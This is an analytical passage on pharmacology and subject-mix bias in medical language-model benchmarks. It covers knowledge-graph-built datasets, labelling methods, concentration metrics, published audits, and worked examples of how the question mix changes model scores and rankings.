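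Part of the bias toward drugs comes from the patient records, which have a coded list of medicines but none of symptoms or examination findings. Those are mostly in the written summary. A few symptoms have diagnosis codes, but most symptoms never reach the step that looks for triples. For example, if a patient had five diagnoses, two procedures and twelve medicines, the program would look up 60 pairs of a medicine and a diagnosis, but only ten pairs of a procedure and a diagnosis.

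The program can also follow a chain of up to three links when UMLS has no direct one. For example, UMLS may not link lisinopril directly to high blood pressure, but it lists lisinopril as an ACE inhibitor and ACE inhibitors as a treatment for high blood pressure. From these two links, the program infers that lisinopril treats high blood pressure. One fact about a class of drugs can therefore produce a statement for every drug in the class that appears in the records.

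Each fact then leads to samples of four types. The paper's examples all concern treatment for acid reflux:

| Type | Example of a treatment for reflux |
|---|---|
| True, and supported by the record | Omeprazole, which the patient takes |
| True, but not supported | Aluminium hydroxide, an antacid that the record doesn't mention |
| False, though both items are in the record | Atenolol, which the patient takes for high blood pressure |
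| False, and not in the record | Insulin |

This multiplies whatever mix the earlier steps produced. Every additional fact about a treatment brings roughly four more samples with it.

The finished set has 37,144 samples from 2,015 hospital stays. Qu and Färber break them down by relation:

| Relation | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **treats** | 17,540 | 47.2% |
| **may_be_treated_by** | 4,552 | 12.3% |
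| related_to | 4,008 | 10.8% |
| classified_as | 3,774 | 10.2% |
| subset_includes | 1,568 | 4.2% |
| **contraindicated_class_of** | 1,250 | 3.4% |
| **has_pharmacologic_class** | 854 | 2.3% |
| causes | 808 | 2.2% |
| prevents | 748 | 2.0% |
| diagnoses | 738 | 2.0% |
| associated_with | 588 | 1.6% |
| defining_characteristic_of | 230 | 0.6% |
| manifestation_of | 56 | 0.2% |
| sign_or_symptom_of | 12 | 0.03% |
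| may_be_diagnosed_by | 4 | 0.01% |
| Three others | 414 | 1.1% |

The four relations in bold cover treatments, contraindications and drug classes. They supply 24,196 samples, or 65% of the set. Another 1,040 samples, or 2.8%, come from the five relations that most clearly concern symptoms or diagnosis ("diagnoses", "defining_characteristic_of", "manifestation_of", "sign_or_symptom_of" and "may_be_diagnosed_by").

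The 65% is an upper limit for drug questions within those four relations, because "treats" can also link a disease to an operation or another procedure. Some drug questions may also fall under other relations in the table, such as "prevents" or "related_to". A proper count would require reading a sample of the statements.

Qu and Färber's statement that the distribution reflects "the clinical diversity of the benchmark" is generous, because the relations on symptoms and diagnosis supply less than 3% of the samples. A large share of treatment questions would suit a test of whether a model can check a hospital patient's medicines. But the paper's subtitle calls MediEval a "unified medical benchmark", and a MediEval score is very weak evidence of whether a model can diagnose a patient.

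They also found no systematic differences in performance between relation types. This is reassuring about treatments, since a tenth of the samples form the test set and about 1,750 of those should use "treats". But the test set should contain only about one sample with "sign_or_symptom_of", so the comparison would not detect a model that was very poor at symptoms.

### MHGraphBench

In MediEval, much of the bias toward drugs comes from the hospital records and UMLS. *MHGraphBench* shows that the choice of question formats can also produce a drug-heavy question set, even when drugs are a small part of the graph.

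Its builders picked 42 psychiatric conditions in PrimeKG, including schizophrenia, panic disorder and anorexia nervosa, and took every direct link to them. They then kept seven relations, three of which link drugs to diseases. This left 4,621 triples. The table compares the triples with the questions that the benchmark tags with each relation:

| Relation | Triples | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Disease–protein | 3,565 | 2,983 |
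| **Contraindication** | 556 | 3,348 |
| **Indication** | 234 | 1,629 |
| Disease–disease | 84 | 95 |
| Disease–phenotype | 82 | 93 |
| **Off-label use** | 54 | 239 |
| Exposure–disease | 46 | 63 |

The drug relations account for 18% of the triples but 62% of the questions. Symptoms, which fall under "disease–phenotype", account for about 1% of the questions, although diagnosis depends heavily on what patients describe.

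The benchmark is drug-heavy because five of its nine tasks cover only drugs and diseases. In one, the model has to classify the relation between a drug and a disease as indication, contraindication, off-label use or no relation. The other four give the model a drug linked to one disease and a second disease linked to the first. In two of these, the model has to decide whether the graph links the drug to the second disease, and in the other two it has to choose which relation fits. One task in each pair also provides short extracts of text about the drug and the diseases.

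The five drug tasks also make up most of the overall score. The paper's preferred average leaves out a task with only seven questions and weights the other eight equally, so the drug tasks account for 62.5% of the score, even without counting any drug questions in the general fact-checking task.

Accuracy also depends on the type of drug question. Across 15 models, average accuracy was 59.1% on indications but 35.8% on contraindications, the lowest for any of the seven relations. Contraindications make up 40% of the questions tagged with a relation, compared with 12% of the triples. A builder who chose more indications would have reported higher scores from the same models and graph.

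Talking therapy is a standard treatment for many of the 42 conditions, but it can't be the answer to any of these questions because PrimeKG doesn't include it. The paper describes the score as agreement with a selected part of PrimeKG, and says that it doesn't measure clinical safety or cover the full breadth of psychiatric care. The large share of drug questions is easier to defend in a test of that agreement, but it would be a serious flaw if someone cited the score as evidence that a model understands mental illness.

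### MedKGEval

MedKGEval, a set of simulated consultations, includes drug facts that were added on purpose. One language model plays the patient, the model being tested plays the doctor, and a third model marks each reply. The facts come from a graph based on PrimeKG in the English version and on CMeKG, a similar graph, in the Chinese version.

Yu and colleagues started with diseases and their symptoms and drugs, then added each drug's indications, contraindications, precautions and interactions. They also extracted triples, with an emphasis on pharmacology, from two sets of exam questions, MedQA and NLPEC. NLPEC comes from China's licensing exam for pharmacists, so this is another medical benchmark that draws on an exam for a different profession. The resulting graph contains 165,976 adverse reactions and 54,203 indications.

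Yu and colleagues set the final subject mix directly, at 500 medication consultations and 500 diagnostic ones in each language, so none of this determined it. Drugs would still be the subject of half the consultations if the graph had contained ten times as many drug facts. Readers can see that this share was chosen, whether or not it is the right one, and the two kinds of consultation are scored separately.

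The graph's weakness on symptoms still affects the consultations. In a medication consultation, the simulated patient asks about one stored fact at a time, such as whether a drug is safe with high blood pressure, and the marker checks whether the reply is correct and complete. In a diagnostic consultation, the patient reveals one or two symptoms at a time and the model can ask for more. If the model asks about something that isn't in the graph, the program makes up a plausible answer. A good doctor asks many such questions, partly to rule out diseases, and the answers may have no medical source.

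### What graphs do well

Despite these problems, builders have good reasons to use knowledge graphs, including scale. *Generating a biomedical knowledge graph question answering dataset* (Yan, 2025) describes a set of 83,999 question-and-answer pairs made from PrimeKG, which would take a committee of doctors years to write by hand. Earlier sets in the field typically had a few hundred pairs. To make Yan's set, a program picks out small pieces of the graph with two to four items, a database query confirms the answer, and a language model writes the question.

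A graph also lets the builder keep questions up to date. When a drug gets a new warning, the builder can change the triple and regenerate the affected questions. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that a graph offers variety, because a program can keep producing new cases from it after exam papers run out.

Answers can also be traced. When a model's answer differs from the key, a researcher can look up the triple and often the database it came from, whereas an old exam question from a website usually has an answer but no source. In MediEval, two medically trained people checked 200 samples and agreed on 194 of them. Because the program follows fixed rules, Qu and Färber could attribute the errors to the medical vocabularies or the hospital records.

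Finally, each question can keep the label of the relation it came from. For programs that predict missing links in a graph, Bonner and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each relation, because a few very common relations can distort the average. The same advice works for medical questions. Qu and Färber show in a short table that MediEval has 17,540 samples for "treats" and 12 for "sign_or_symptom_of". MedQA has no such labels, so someone would have to classify its questions before counting them this way.

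## How the subject mix is measured, and what audits have found

Measuring a subject mix involves labeling each question, counting the labels, and converting the counts into a figure that can be compared across benchmarks. The labels matter most, because if drug questions have no label of their own, or are put under another label first, later calculations can't recover them.

### Three ways to label questions

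The easiest labels to get are those that come with the source. Exam collections often sort their questions by subject, and a question made from a knowledge graph can take its labels from the graph. *Performance of large language models in numerical vs. semantic medical knowledge* (2024) describes a graph-based set, EBMQA, in which each question has several labels, including its medical discipline and prevalence. Some of the labels come from SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of clinical terms. To test models on the numerical questions, the team drew the same number of questions from each category of a label, so a discipline with many questions couldn't dominate the comparison.

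Source labels are only as good as the source's filing system. In MedMCQA's test set, 11% of the questions have the label "Unknown".

Doctors can instead read the questions and label them by hand. Labeling all of MedMCQA would take one doctor about 3,200 hours at one minute per question, but a sample is often enough. If a doctor reads 200 randomly chosen questions and finds 30 drug questions, the estimated share is 15%, give or take about five percentage points.

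The third way is to have a language model label every question and have people check a sample. For PersianMedQA, Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a medical specialist agreed with more than 90% of its labels on 200 random questions. They acknowledge that with only one checker, they couldn't measure how often two doctors would agree.

A check like this also gives little evidence of how well the model labels subjects with few questions. A random sample of 200 of these questions would include only about 2 to 12 on pharmacology. The model could mislabel most of those and still agree with the specialist on more than 90% of the sample.

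### S-MedQA, step by step

In *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe their labelling in enough detail to follow. They built S-MedQA so that hospitals could test a model on a single specialty, such as cardiology. It contains more than 24,000 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, with specialty labels.

They started with the 55 specialties that the European Union recognises and asked GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, to choose one for each question. With a single prompt, it chose correctly between 72.8% and 80.2% of the time, depending on the wording. The team therefore used five prompts and accepted a label only if enough of the five answers agreed:

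| Answers that must agree | Labels that are correct | Questions that get a label |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 94.8% | 69.0% |
| All 5 | 97.8% | 49.2% |

These figures come from a medical expert who checked 1,000 random questions from the training set. Three medical graduate students checked 200 of the same questions, and agreement among the four was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The expert also labelled the whole validation and test sets by hand.

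The accuracy figures exclude questions whose main specialty was ambiguous, as it is for many drug questions. Accuracy on all questions is therefore probably lower.

Using a stricter vote to get cleaner labels also changes the subject mix. When the team required all five answers to agree instead of three, 71% of cardiology questions remained but only 36% of paediatrics questions did, probably because a sick child's disease usually also belongs to another specialty. Cardiology's share of the set rose from 12% to about 15%, and paediatrics' share fell from 6% to 4%.

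Yan and colleagues dropped the 3,518 questions under "Others", including questions on medical ethics and clinical trial design. They then kept 15 specialties with more than 500 questions each.

Finally, they developed a way to give a question several labels, based on a statistical method called conformal prediction. GPT-3.5 labels the same question 20 times, and the program keeps every specialty whose frequency is above a cutoff. For example, if the model answers neurology 12 times, emergency medicine seven times and internal medicine once, the frequencies are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The team set the cutoff using 200 questions that people had labelled, then tried the method on another 100.

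The results were poor. The program's labels matched the human ones completely for only 24 of the 100 questions. Of the labels it gave, 69% were correct, but it found only 52% of the labels that people had given. It averaged 1.55 labels per question, so about 1.07 of them were correct:

human labels per question ≈ 1.07 / 0.52 ≈ 2.1

Annotators assigned about two specialties to the average question, so a scheme that allows only one label per question discards about half of their labels.

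The single labels reflect real differences in clinical content. The team compared the clinical terms in the training and test questions of six specialties and found that the overlap averaged 63.4% within a specialty and 32.8% between different ones.

### How labelling errors distort a count

Ponce-López (2024), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Classification of Medical Subjects*, trained a small language model to sort MedMCQA's questions by subject. It classified 68% of the development questions and 60% of the test questions correctly. Always guessing dentistry would probably score between 20% and 32%, so the model had learned a good deal about telling the subjects apart.

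The paper says this beats the state of the art, but the earlier scores it lists for comparison appear to measure how often models *answered* MedMCQA's questions correctly, which is a different task. Today's much larger models would probably sort the questions by subject better, but no model could reach 100% without reproducing the source's arbitrary choices, such as whether a lithium question belongs to psychiatry or pharmacology.

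Labelling errors don't simply cancel out in the count. Suppose a model correctly flags 70% of the drug questions in a set and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

measured share = (true share × 0.70) + ((1 − true share) × 0.05)

If drug questions make up 10% of the set, the model labels 11.5% of questions as drug questions, which is close. If they make up 65%, it labels only 47% that way, because it misses far more drug questions than it wrongly adds. A labeller with these error rates would make a drug-heavy benchmark look much more balanced than it is.

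A human check can correct for this. Once people have measured the two error rates on a sample, anyone can solve the formula for the true share:

true share = (measured share − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05)

This requires separate error rates for drug questions and for other questions, but most builders report a single accuracy figure for all subjects.

### Where drug questions disappear

*MediQAl* (2025), a French medical benchmark, includes open-ended questions that a language model sorted by subject. The model was prompted to select only the most relevant of 34 subjects, including pharmacology, cardiology and psychiatry. If it labels a question about which drug to give for heart failure as cardiology, counting only the pharmacology labels leaves out that drug question.

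Pharmacology was also one of the 55 options in S-MedQA, but the instructions discouraged the model from choosing it. The second of the five prompts includes worked examples. One is a question about which drug would best control the heart rate of a woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat. The answer is digoxin, and the example labels the question as cardiology.

In another example, a woman who takes natalizumab for Crohn's disease begins to have trouble walking. The task is to identify the diagnosis, and the question is labeled neurology. The answer is probably progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a brain infection that is a known risk of natalizumab.

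Both specialty labels are reasonable, since a cardiologist would normally treat the first patient and a neurologist the second. But both questions are also about drugs, and neither would be counted as pharmacology.

Pharmacology is not one of S-MedQA's 15 specialties. Apparently no more than 500 of the roughly 30,600 questions with an agreed label, or less than 2%, were labeled pharmacology. In MedMCQA's test set, the share is about 5% by the dataset's own labels, which miss many drug questions.

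Allowing more labels doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yan and colleagues discuss a question that describes a man whose stroke symptoms disappear after drug treatment and asks what he most likely received. GPT-3.5's labels were split between neurology and emergency medicine, and the expert thought both applied. Nobody seems to have proposed pharmacology, although the question asks for the name of a drug.

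A better approach is to keep the specialty label and add a separate yes-or-no check of whether each item is a drug question. If 100 questions in a set of 1,000 have the pharmacology label, and 20% of the other 900 are also drug questions, the true share is 28%, not the 10% found by counting labels.

### Three measures of concentration

Once the questions have subject labels, a few simple measures can describe how uneven the mix is. Suppose a benchmark has ten subjects and one of them has 65% of the questions, which is also the share of MediEval's samples that come from its treatment and drug relations. The other nine split the rest equally, at about 3.9% each.

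The *largest share* is 65%. This is easy to understand, but it ignores how the rest is divided.

The *effective number of subjects* takes every share into account:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

= 1 / (0.65² + 9 × 0.0389²)

≈ 1 / 0.436 ≈ 2.3

A set split equally among ten subjects would score 10, and a set with only one subject would score 1. The example nominally covers ten subjects but scores about 2.3, so it is only slightly less concentrated than a set split equally between two.

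Economists use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, applied it to mentions of language model families in medical papers. On their scale, 10,000 means that every mention is of one family. The index fell from 5,424 in early 2023 to 1,281 in spring 2026, equivalent to a rise from 1.8 to 7.8 effective families. The number of families mentioned at least once rose from 5 to 37, so a simple count would greatly overstate the field's variety. Counting the subjects in a benchmark can overstate its variety in the same way.

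The *distance from a target mix* compares each subject's share with the share it should have:

distance = ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between actual and target shares)

If the target is an equal mix, each of the ten subjects should have 10%:

distance = ½ × (|0.65 − 0.10| + 9 × |0.0389 − 0.10|) = 0.55

This means 55% of the questions would have to change subject to make the mix equal. A distance of 0 is a perfect match with the target. The equal mix is only a convenient reference point. If the target were 65% drug questions, the same benchmark could have a distance of 0, while the other two measures would not change.

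MedMCQA shows how the measures behave on real questions. The table uses the subject counts for its test set and for the 500-question sample in *Second Opinion Matters*, leaving out "Unknown":

| Question set | Largest subject | Effective number of subjects | Distance from an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-subject example | 65% | 2.3 of 10 | 0.55 |
| MedMCQA test set | Dentistry, 22% | 10.5 of 20 | 0.33 |
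| 500-question MedMCQA sample | Dentistry, 32% | 7.2 of 20 | 0.39 |

Both sets are clearly uneven, but pharmacology isn't the reason. The largest share and the effective number of subjects would be the same if dentistry and pharmacology swapped shares, so an audit should always name the largest subject too.

The results also depend on the list of labels. If MedMCQA split dentistry into subjects such as oral surgery and orthodontics, the effective number would rise without any change to the questions. When questions have several labels, the shares add up to more than 100%, so the auditor has to divide each question among its labels before using these formulas. This adjustment isn't needed when a yes-or-no check is used to measure the share of drug questions.

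### MedCheck's review of 56 benchmarks

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks against MedCheck, their checklist of 46 criteria. A language model read each benchmark's paper and documentation and suggested scores, and researchers with experience in clinical informatics checked and corrected them.

In an audit of 56 benchmarks, reviewers judged 37 (66%) insufficiently diverse or representative. Half of the 56 did not match any formal medical standard, such as SNOMED CT or the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). This makes coverage harder to compare, since each benchmark may name and divide subjects differently. Only 30 of the 56 gave a convincing analysis of their content validity.

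Chen and colleagues also calculated how much of medicine each benchmark covers, using disease groups from the ICD and an official Chinese list of hospital departments:

coverage = (disease groups covered + departments covered) / (all disease groups + all departments)

The average was 21.8%. The most common disease groups were disorders of the muscles, bones and connective tissue (16 benchmarks), skin diseases (15), respiratory diseases (14) and cancers and other tumours (13). Mental disorders were among the rarely covered groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because doctors assess depression and anxiety through interviews, questionnaires and life histories, which are hard to standardise, whereas X-rays and pathology slides are plentiful. They point out that many rarely covered conditions are common in clinics and cause great distress.

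The formula behind the 21.8% figure counts whether a topic is present, not how many questions it has. A benchmark with 900 questions about drugs for high blood pressure and one question on each of the other disease groups and departments would score 100%.

Several of the 56 benchmarks are also deliberately narrow. CheXpert, for example, contains chest X-rays, so it wouldn't be expected to cover psychiatry. The counts for individual diseases seem low too. Only 14 of the 56 are recorded as including any respiratory disease, which is hard to believe when large exam sets like MedQA almost certainly do. The reviewers worked from public documents, and many benchmark builders don't report a breakdown by disease, so the coverage figures probably reflect poor documentation as well as missing questions.

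The main limitation for pharmacology is that the ICD groups classify diseases, so a question about warfarin would count under diseases of the circulatory system, if it counted at all. MedCheck gives good evidence that uneven coverage is common, but it wasn't designed to find a surplus of drug questions.

### MedQA compared with hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues found that MedQA favours diagnosis over treatment by comparing its questions with 100 progress notes on inpatients and 100 on outpatients. They used only the part of each note where the doctor assesses the patient and sets out a plan. A language model then sorted the notes and questions into 15 scenarios, such as diagnosis, treatment or management, drug interaction, and medical ethics.

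Alaa and colleagues' result is the most direct evidence that a leading benchmark can underrepresent treatment, but part of the difference may come from the method. Doctors write the plan section to record what they will do next, so it contains a lot of treatment. The model also had to choose one primary task for each note, although a single note may record a diagnosis of one problem and treatment changes for three others. They report no human check of the labels.

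The comparison doesn't give a total for drug questions either. The 15 scenarios include general questions about a drug, drug interactions, side effects, mechanism of action, treatment efficacy, treatment safety and use in specific populations. Drug questions could fall under any of these, or under "treatment or management", which also covers surgery and physiotherapy, so each category could be small even if drugs were the largest topic overall.

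In a second experiment, Alaa and colleagues used software to find UMLS concepts in all 1,273 MedQA test questions and in real clinical notes. The notes contained far more concepts, many of them irrelevant to the clinical decision, whereas exam writers mostly leave out details the candidate doesn't need. The software also sorts concepts into types, including medicines, but counting the medicines a question mentions would overstate its pharmacology content, because many patients in exam questions take a drug that has nothing to do with the answer.

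A third experiment tested whether success on MedQA predicts success with real patients. The team classified each question's correct answer as a drug or a diagnosis and found about ten patient notes with the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They removed the plan and tested models on the rest. Results for two of the models, both now old, were:

| Model | MedQA | Matched patient cases | Cases matched to questions it got right |
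|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |

GPT-4 was barely more likely to succeed on a real case when it had correctly answered a similar MedQA question. Llama 3 did worse than GPT-4 on MedQA but much better on the real cases. However, GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because it often gave no answer to the real cases.

Alaa and colleagues looked up the drugs in RxNorm, a US catalogue of medicines. A program could easily find many drug questions by flagging every benchmark question whose correct answer appears in that catalogue. It would miss questions about doses and side effects, so its count would be a minimum. Alaa and colleagues don't report the patient results separately for drugs and diagnoses, so we can't tell whether MedQA is a better guide to a model's prescribing or to its diagnosing.

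### Two systematic reviews

Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 247 studies found in a search from January 2025. They sorted the studies, which often used their own questions or cases instead of a public benchmark, into 19 specialties:

| Specialty | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 57 | 23.1% |
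| Surgery | 40 | 16.2% |
| Radiology | 35 | 14.2% |
| Ophthalmology | 24 | 9.7% |
| Emergency medicine | 16 | 6.5% |
| Paediatrics | 11 | 4.5% |
| Psychiatry | 7 | 2.8% |
| General practice | 3 | 1.2% |

The other 11 specialties range from orthopaedics, with 19 studies, to rehabilitation, with three. A study could have more than one specialty. Across all 19 specialties, the effective number of specialties is about 10.9, so the research is uneven but not dominated by a single field. The low count for general practice, with three studies, stands out most because many patients first take a health problem there.

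GPT-5 mini assigned the specialties. Matsuoka and colleagues report 98.9% agreement in an automated check, but that check covered different labels, which recorded whether a study measured qualities such as accuracy, fairness or privacy. They did not compare either set of labels with an independent human standard, which makes small differences between specialties unreliable.

Their list has no pharmacology category, so a study of whether a chatbot recognises dangerous drug combinations in older patients would probably count as internal medicine. The 23.1% could therefore include many drug studies or very few.

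Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. They classified 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of clinical practice and three as a mixture. They also rated whether each benchmark's questions represent the breadth of practice, specialties and difficulty that its developers say it covers.

Their ratings are much more favorable than MedCheck's. In their table, 27 of the 39 benchmarks get a "yes" for representativeness, 12 get "cannot tell" and none gets a "no". MedMCQA gets a "yes" despite having a large share of dentistry questions and only six test questions on psychiatry. The medical parts of MMLU also get a "yes", although they have no pharmacology section.

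Gong and colleagues judged each benchmark against its builders' claims, so a dental benchmark can count as fully representative by covering only dentistry. MedCheck's coverage formula instead compares every benchmark with the whole of medicine. Gong and colleagues' standard is fairer to specialised benchmarks, but it works only if builders state their claims clearly and reviewers check them against a count of the questions. Their review gives the size and source of each benchmark, but no breakdown by subject.

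### Which subjects are crowded

These audits count different things, so their percentages can't be averaged or ranked. MedCheck's 66% is a share of benchmarks. Matsuoka and colleagues' 23.1% is a share of studies, so a test with 20 questions counts as much as one with 20,000. Alaa and colleagues compared individual questions with individual notes.

Still, the audits agree that coverage is often concentrated in a few areas, though the areas differ. Questions concentrate on internal medicine in the safety-oriented studies and on diagnosis in MedQA. Subject counts for single benchmarks suggest a concentration on dentistry in MedMCQA, on paediatrics and surgery in PersianMedQA, and on drugs in some of the sets made from knowledge graphs. Pharmacology bias therefore affects particular benchmarks rather than medical question sets in general.

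The audits are weaker evidence that pharmacology bias is rare, because none of them would reliably have detected a large surplus of drug questions. MedCheck and the safety review sort by disease or specialty, Gong and colleagues don't count subjects, and Alaa and colleagues divide drug questions among several scenarios. A doctor could measure the surplus in MedQA by checking the whole test set for drug questions, which would take about 21 hours at one minute per question.

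## How the subject mix changes scores and rankings

A surplus of drug questions changes a model's score only if the model does better or worse on drugs than on the rest of the test. Models often score differently on drugs, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, but some of the published gaps between subjects are based on very few questions.

### The score as a weighted average

A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy in each subject, with each subject weighted by its share of the questions:

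overall accuracy = sum over subjects of (share × accuracy)

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's questions concern drugs, and a model correctly answers 90% of those and 70% of the others. Its score is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.76.

With only two groups, drug questions and others, the formula can be rearranged:

overall accuracy = accuracy on others + drug share × (accuracy on drugs − accuracy on others)

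The part in brackets is the gap between the model's scores on the two groups. If the gap is zero, every mix gives the same score. If the model scores 20 points higher on drug questions, each 10-percentage-point increase in the drug share adds 2 points to its overall score.

With more subjects, the distance between two mixes sets a limit on how far the score can move:

largest possible change = distance × (highest subject accuracy − lowest subject accuracy)

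The distance is the share of questions that would have to change subject. A model's score changes most if all of those questions move from its weakest subject to its strongest, or the reverse. If a model's accuracy is between 80% and 90% in every subject, a distance of 0.55 can change its score by at most 5.5 points.

These formulas assume that accuracy within each subject stays the same when the mix changes. That is reasonable if the added questions resemble the existing ones, but not if they are much harder.

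### Drugs and symptoms in MKJ

One of the widest published gaps between subjects comes from the Medical Knowledge Judgment dataset (MKJ), 3,000 true-or-false statements that Li and colleagues made from UMLS.

The medical terms came from existing question sets, including LiveQA and ExpertQA. After looking up the terms in UMLS and removing duplicates and errors, the team had 5,820 triples to choose from.

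MKJ started from real questions, so it stayed close to topics that people ask about, but it could also inherit any gaps in the original sets, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The original questions influenced which terms appeared, and UMLS determined which facts came with them.

UMLS gives each item a semantic type, such as "clinical drug" or "sign or symptom". Li and colleagues sorted the statements by the type of the triple's second item and reported the five easiest and five hardest types for the models:

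| Semantic type | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Amino acid, peptide or protein | 0.95 |
| Immunologic factor | 0.95 |
| Temporal concept | 0.95 |
| **Clinical drug** | 0.93 |
| Diagnostic procedure | 0.88 |
| Congenital abnormality | 0.65 |
| Neoplastic process (tumours) | 0.64 |
| Physiologic function | 0.61 |
| **Hormone** | 0.55 |
| Sign or symptom | 0.41 |

Imagine a test that contains only clinical-drug and symptom statements. The same models would get very different scores depending on the mix:

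80% drugs: 0.80 × 0.93 + 0.20 × 0.41 ≈ 0.83

20% drugs: 0.20 × 0.93 + 0.80 × 0.41 ≈ 0.51

But some drug questions are harder than others. Accuracy was only 0.55 on the "hormone" type, which includes rare steroid drugs such as fluprednisolone and prednisolone hexanoate. If half of the drug questions in the first test were hormone questions, average accuracy on drugs would be 0.74 and the score would fall from 0.83 to about 0.67, even though drugs would still make up 80% of the test.

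Li and colleagues attribute the low accuracies mainly to rare terms. They counted how often the terms appear in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found that the types with low accuracy tended to have rarer terms. Their examples of rare symptom terms are swallow syncope (fainting while swallowing) and asterixis (a flapping tremor of the hands). Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since medical students learn to look for asterixis in liver failure.

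Errors in the answer key may also partly explain the low accuracy on symptom statements. An accuracy of 0.41 is worse than tossing a coin. With three false statements for every true one, the models must have accepted at least 45% of the false symptom statements. Some of those may be true, because the program made false statements by swapping in a random item and checked only that the result wasn't among the triples already collected. A disease can easily cause a symptom that nobody has entered in the database. Swapping drug ingredients is less likely to produce a true statement by accident. For example, one swap produced the statement that a multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, which is plainly wrong, although GPT-4o mini accepted it.

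The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and many were small even then. Current models would probably do better, and the gap might be narrower. MKJ is good evidence that the subject mix can change a score by tens of points, but weaker evidence that models are this bad at questions about symptoms.

### How a ranking can reverse

The mix can also decide which of two models comes first. Suppose model A gets 95% of drug questions and 60% of the others right, while model B gets 85% and 80%. The table gives their scores at some of the drug shares found in earlier sections:

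| Drug share | Where it comes from | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | MedMCQA's test set, by its pharmacology label | 61.8% | 80.3% |
| 65% | MediEval's treatment and drug relations | 82.8% | 83.3% |
| 67% | The point where A and B tie | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 89% | PrimeKG's nine clinical relations, sampled uniformly | 91.2% | 84.5% |

The tie comes at a share that depends on the two models' leads:

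drug share at the tie = B's lead on other questions / (B's lead on other questions + A's lead on drugs)

= 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10) = two thirds

Model A comes first only when more than two thirds of the questions are about drugs. If one model were better on both drug and non-drug questions, it would come first with any mix.

Something similar happens with two real models in *MediQAl*, the French benchmark. On its open-ended questions, which another language model marked, OpenAI's o3 averaged 82.2 out of 100 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 74.3. On pharmacology, DeepSeek-R1 led 75.6 to 68.9. If these scores stayed the same regardless of the number of questions, DeepSeek-R1 would outscore o3 on a test with more than about 54% pharmacology.

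MediQAl's pharmacology rankings probably wouldn't hold, because every model's score is consistent with an average over just nine questions, each marked out of ten. DeepSeek-R1's lead therefore amounts to six marks out of 90, which a single badly judged answer could produce. In MediQAl's separate "pharmacy" category, o3 led by 86.5 to 79.3.

### Newer evidence of uneven ability

Several studies of newer models also found large differences between medical topics. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on 11 topics adapted from the USMLE Step 1 outline. It drew 100 questions per topic from a pool that combined MedQA, MedMCQA and the harder MedXpertQA.

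Instead of simply counting right answers, they used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how able each candidate is and how hard each question is at the same time:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2.

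GPT-5 had the highest ability in eight of the 11 topics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led in two. Kimi K2, which was well down the overall ranking, led in communication skills with an ability of 2.04 against GPT-5's 1.05. That result needs caution, as Luo and colleagues say, because only 31 communication questions remained after they removed questions that didn't seem to measure the same ability as the rest of their topic.

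Even if Kimi K2's lead in communication is real, it would rarely change the overall ranking. Given the models' average abilities in Luo and colleagues' study, communication would need more than 60% of the weight for Kimi K2 to overtake GPT-5, but it made up 1.4% of the original pool of questions.

Each topic has its own scale, with the average of all the models set to zero, so the scores can be used to compare models within a topic but not to tell which topic is hardest. Luo and colleagues also conclude that models in general are weak at communication, because the top 15 averaged only 0.89 there. The low figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it means only that the top 15 were less far ahead of the other models in communication than in other topics.

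The 11 topics don't include pharmacology either. A question about a heart drug would normally count as cardiovascular, so the study is evidence that models do better on some topics than others, but not that they are better or worse at drug questions.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities, instead of exam questions, across 38 specialties. For each case, a program turned a doctor's advice into a list of what a good answer should include or avoid, and a language model checked the reply against the list. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%.

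Models generally did better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in dentistry, paediatric surgery and allergy. Yan, Ji and colleagues suggest this is because common conditions appear more often in training data, but they didn't test this. Gastroenterology is also the largest specialty, with 375 cases, or 14% of the set. Because it is both large and comparatively easy, it raises the average, so models would probably score slightly lower if every specialty counted equally.

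Models' scores in cardiology, infectious disease, haematology and lung medicine had correlations above 0.9 with one another, so a model that did well in one usually did well in the others. Changing the mix of questions among these four could raise or lower every model's score but would rarely change the ranking. Scores in pathology and radiation oncology were less correlated with the rest, so giving those subjects more weight would be more likely to change the ranking. The weaker correlations may be partly noise, since scores are less reliable in specialties with few questions.

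In MediQAl, o3 averaged 73.2% on questions with a single right answer, but scored 83.2% in dermatology and 59.9% in psychiatry. It also scored below its own average in psychiatry on the other two question types, multiple-answer and open-ended.

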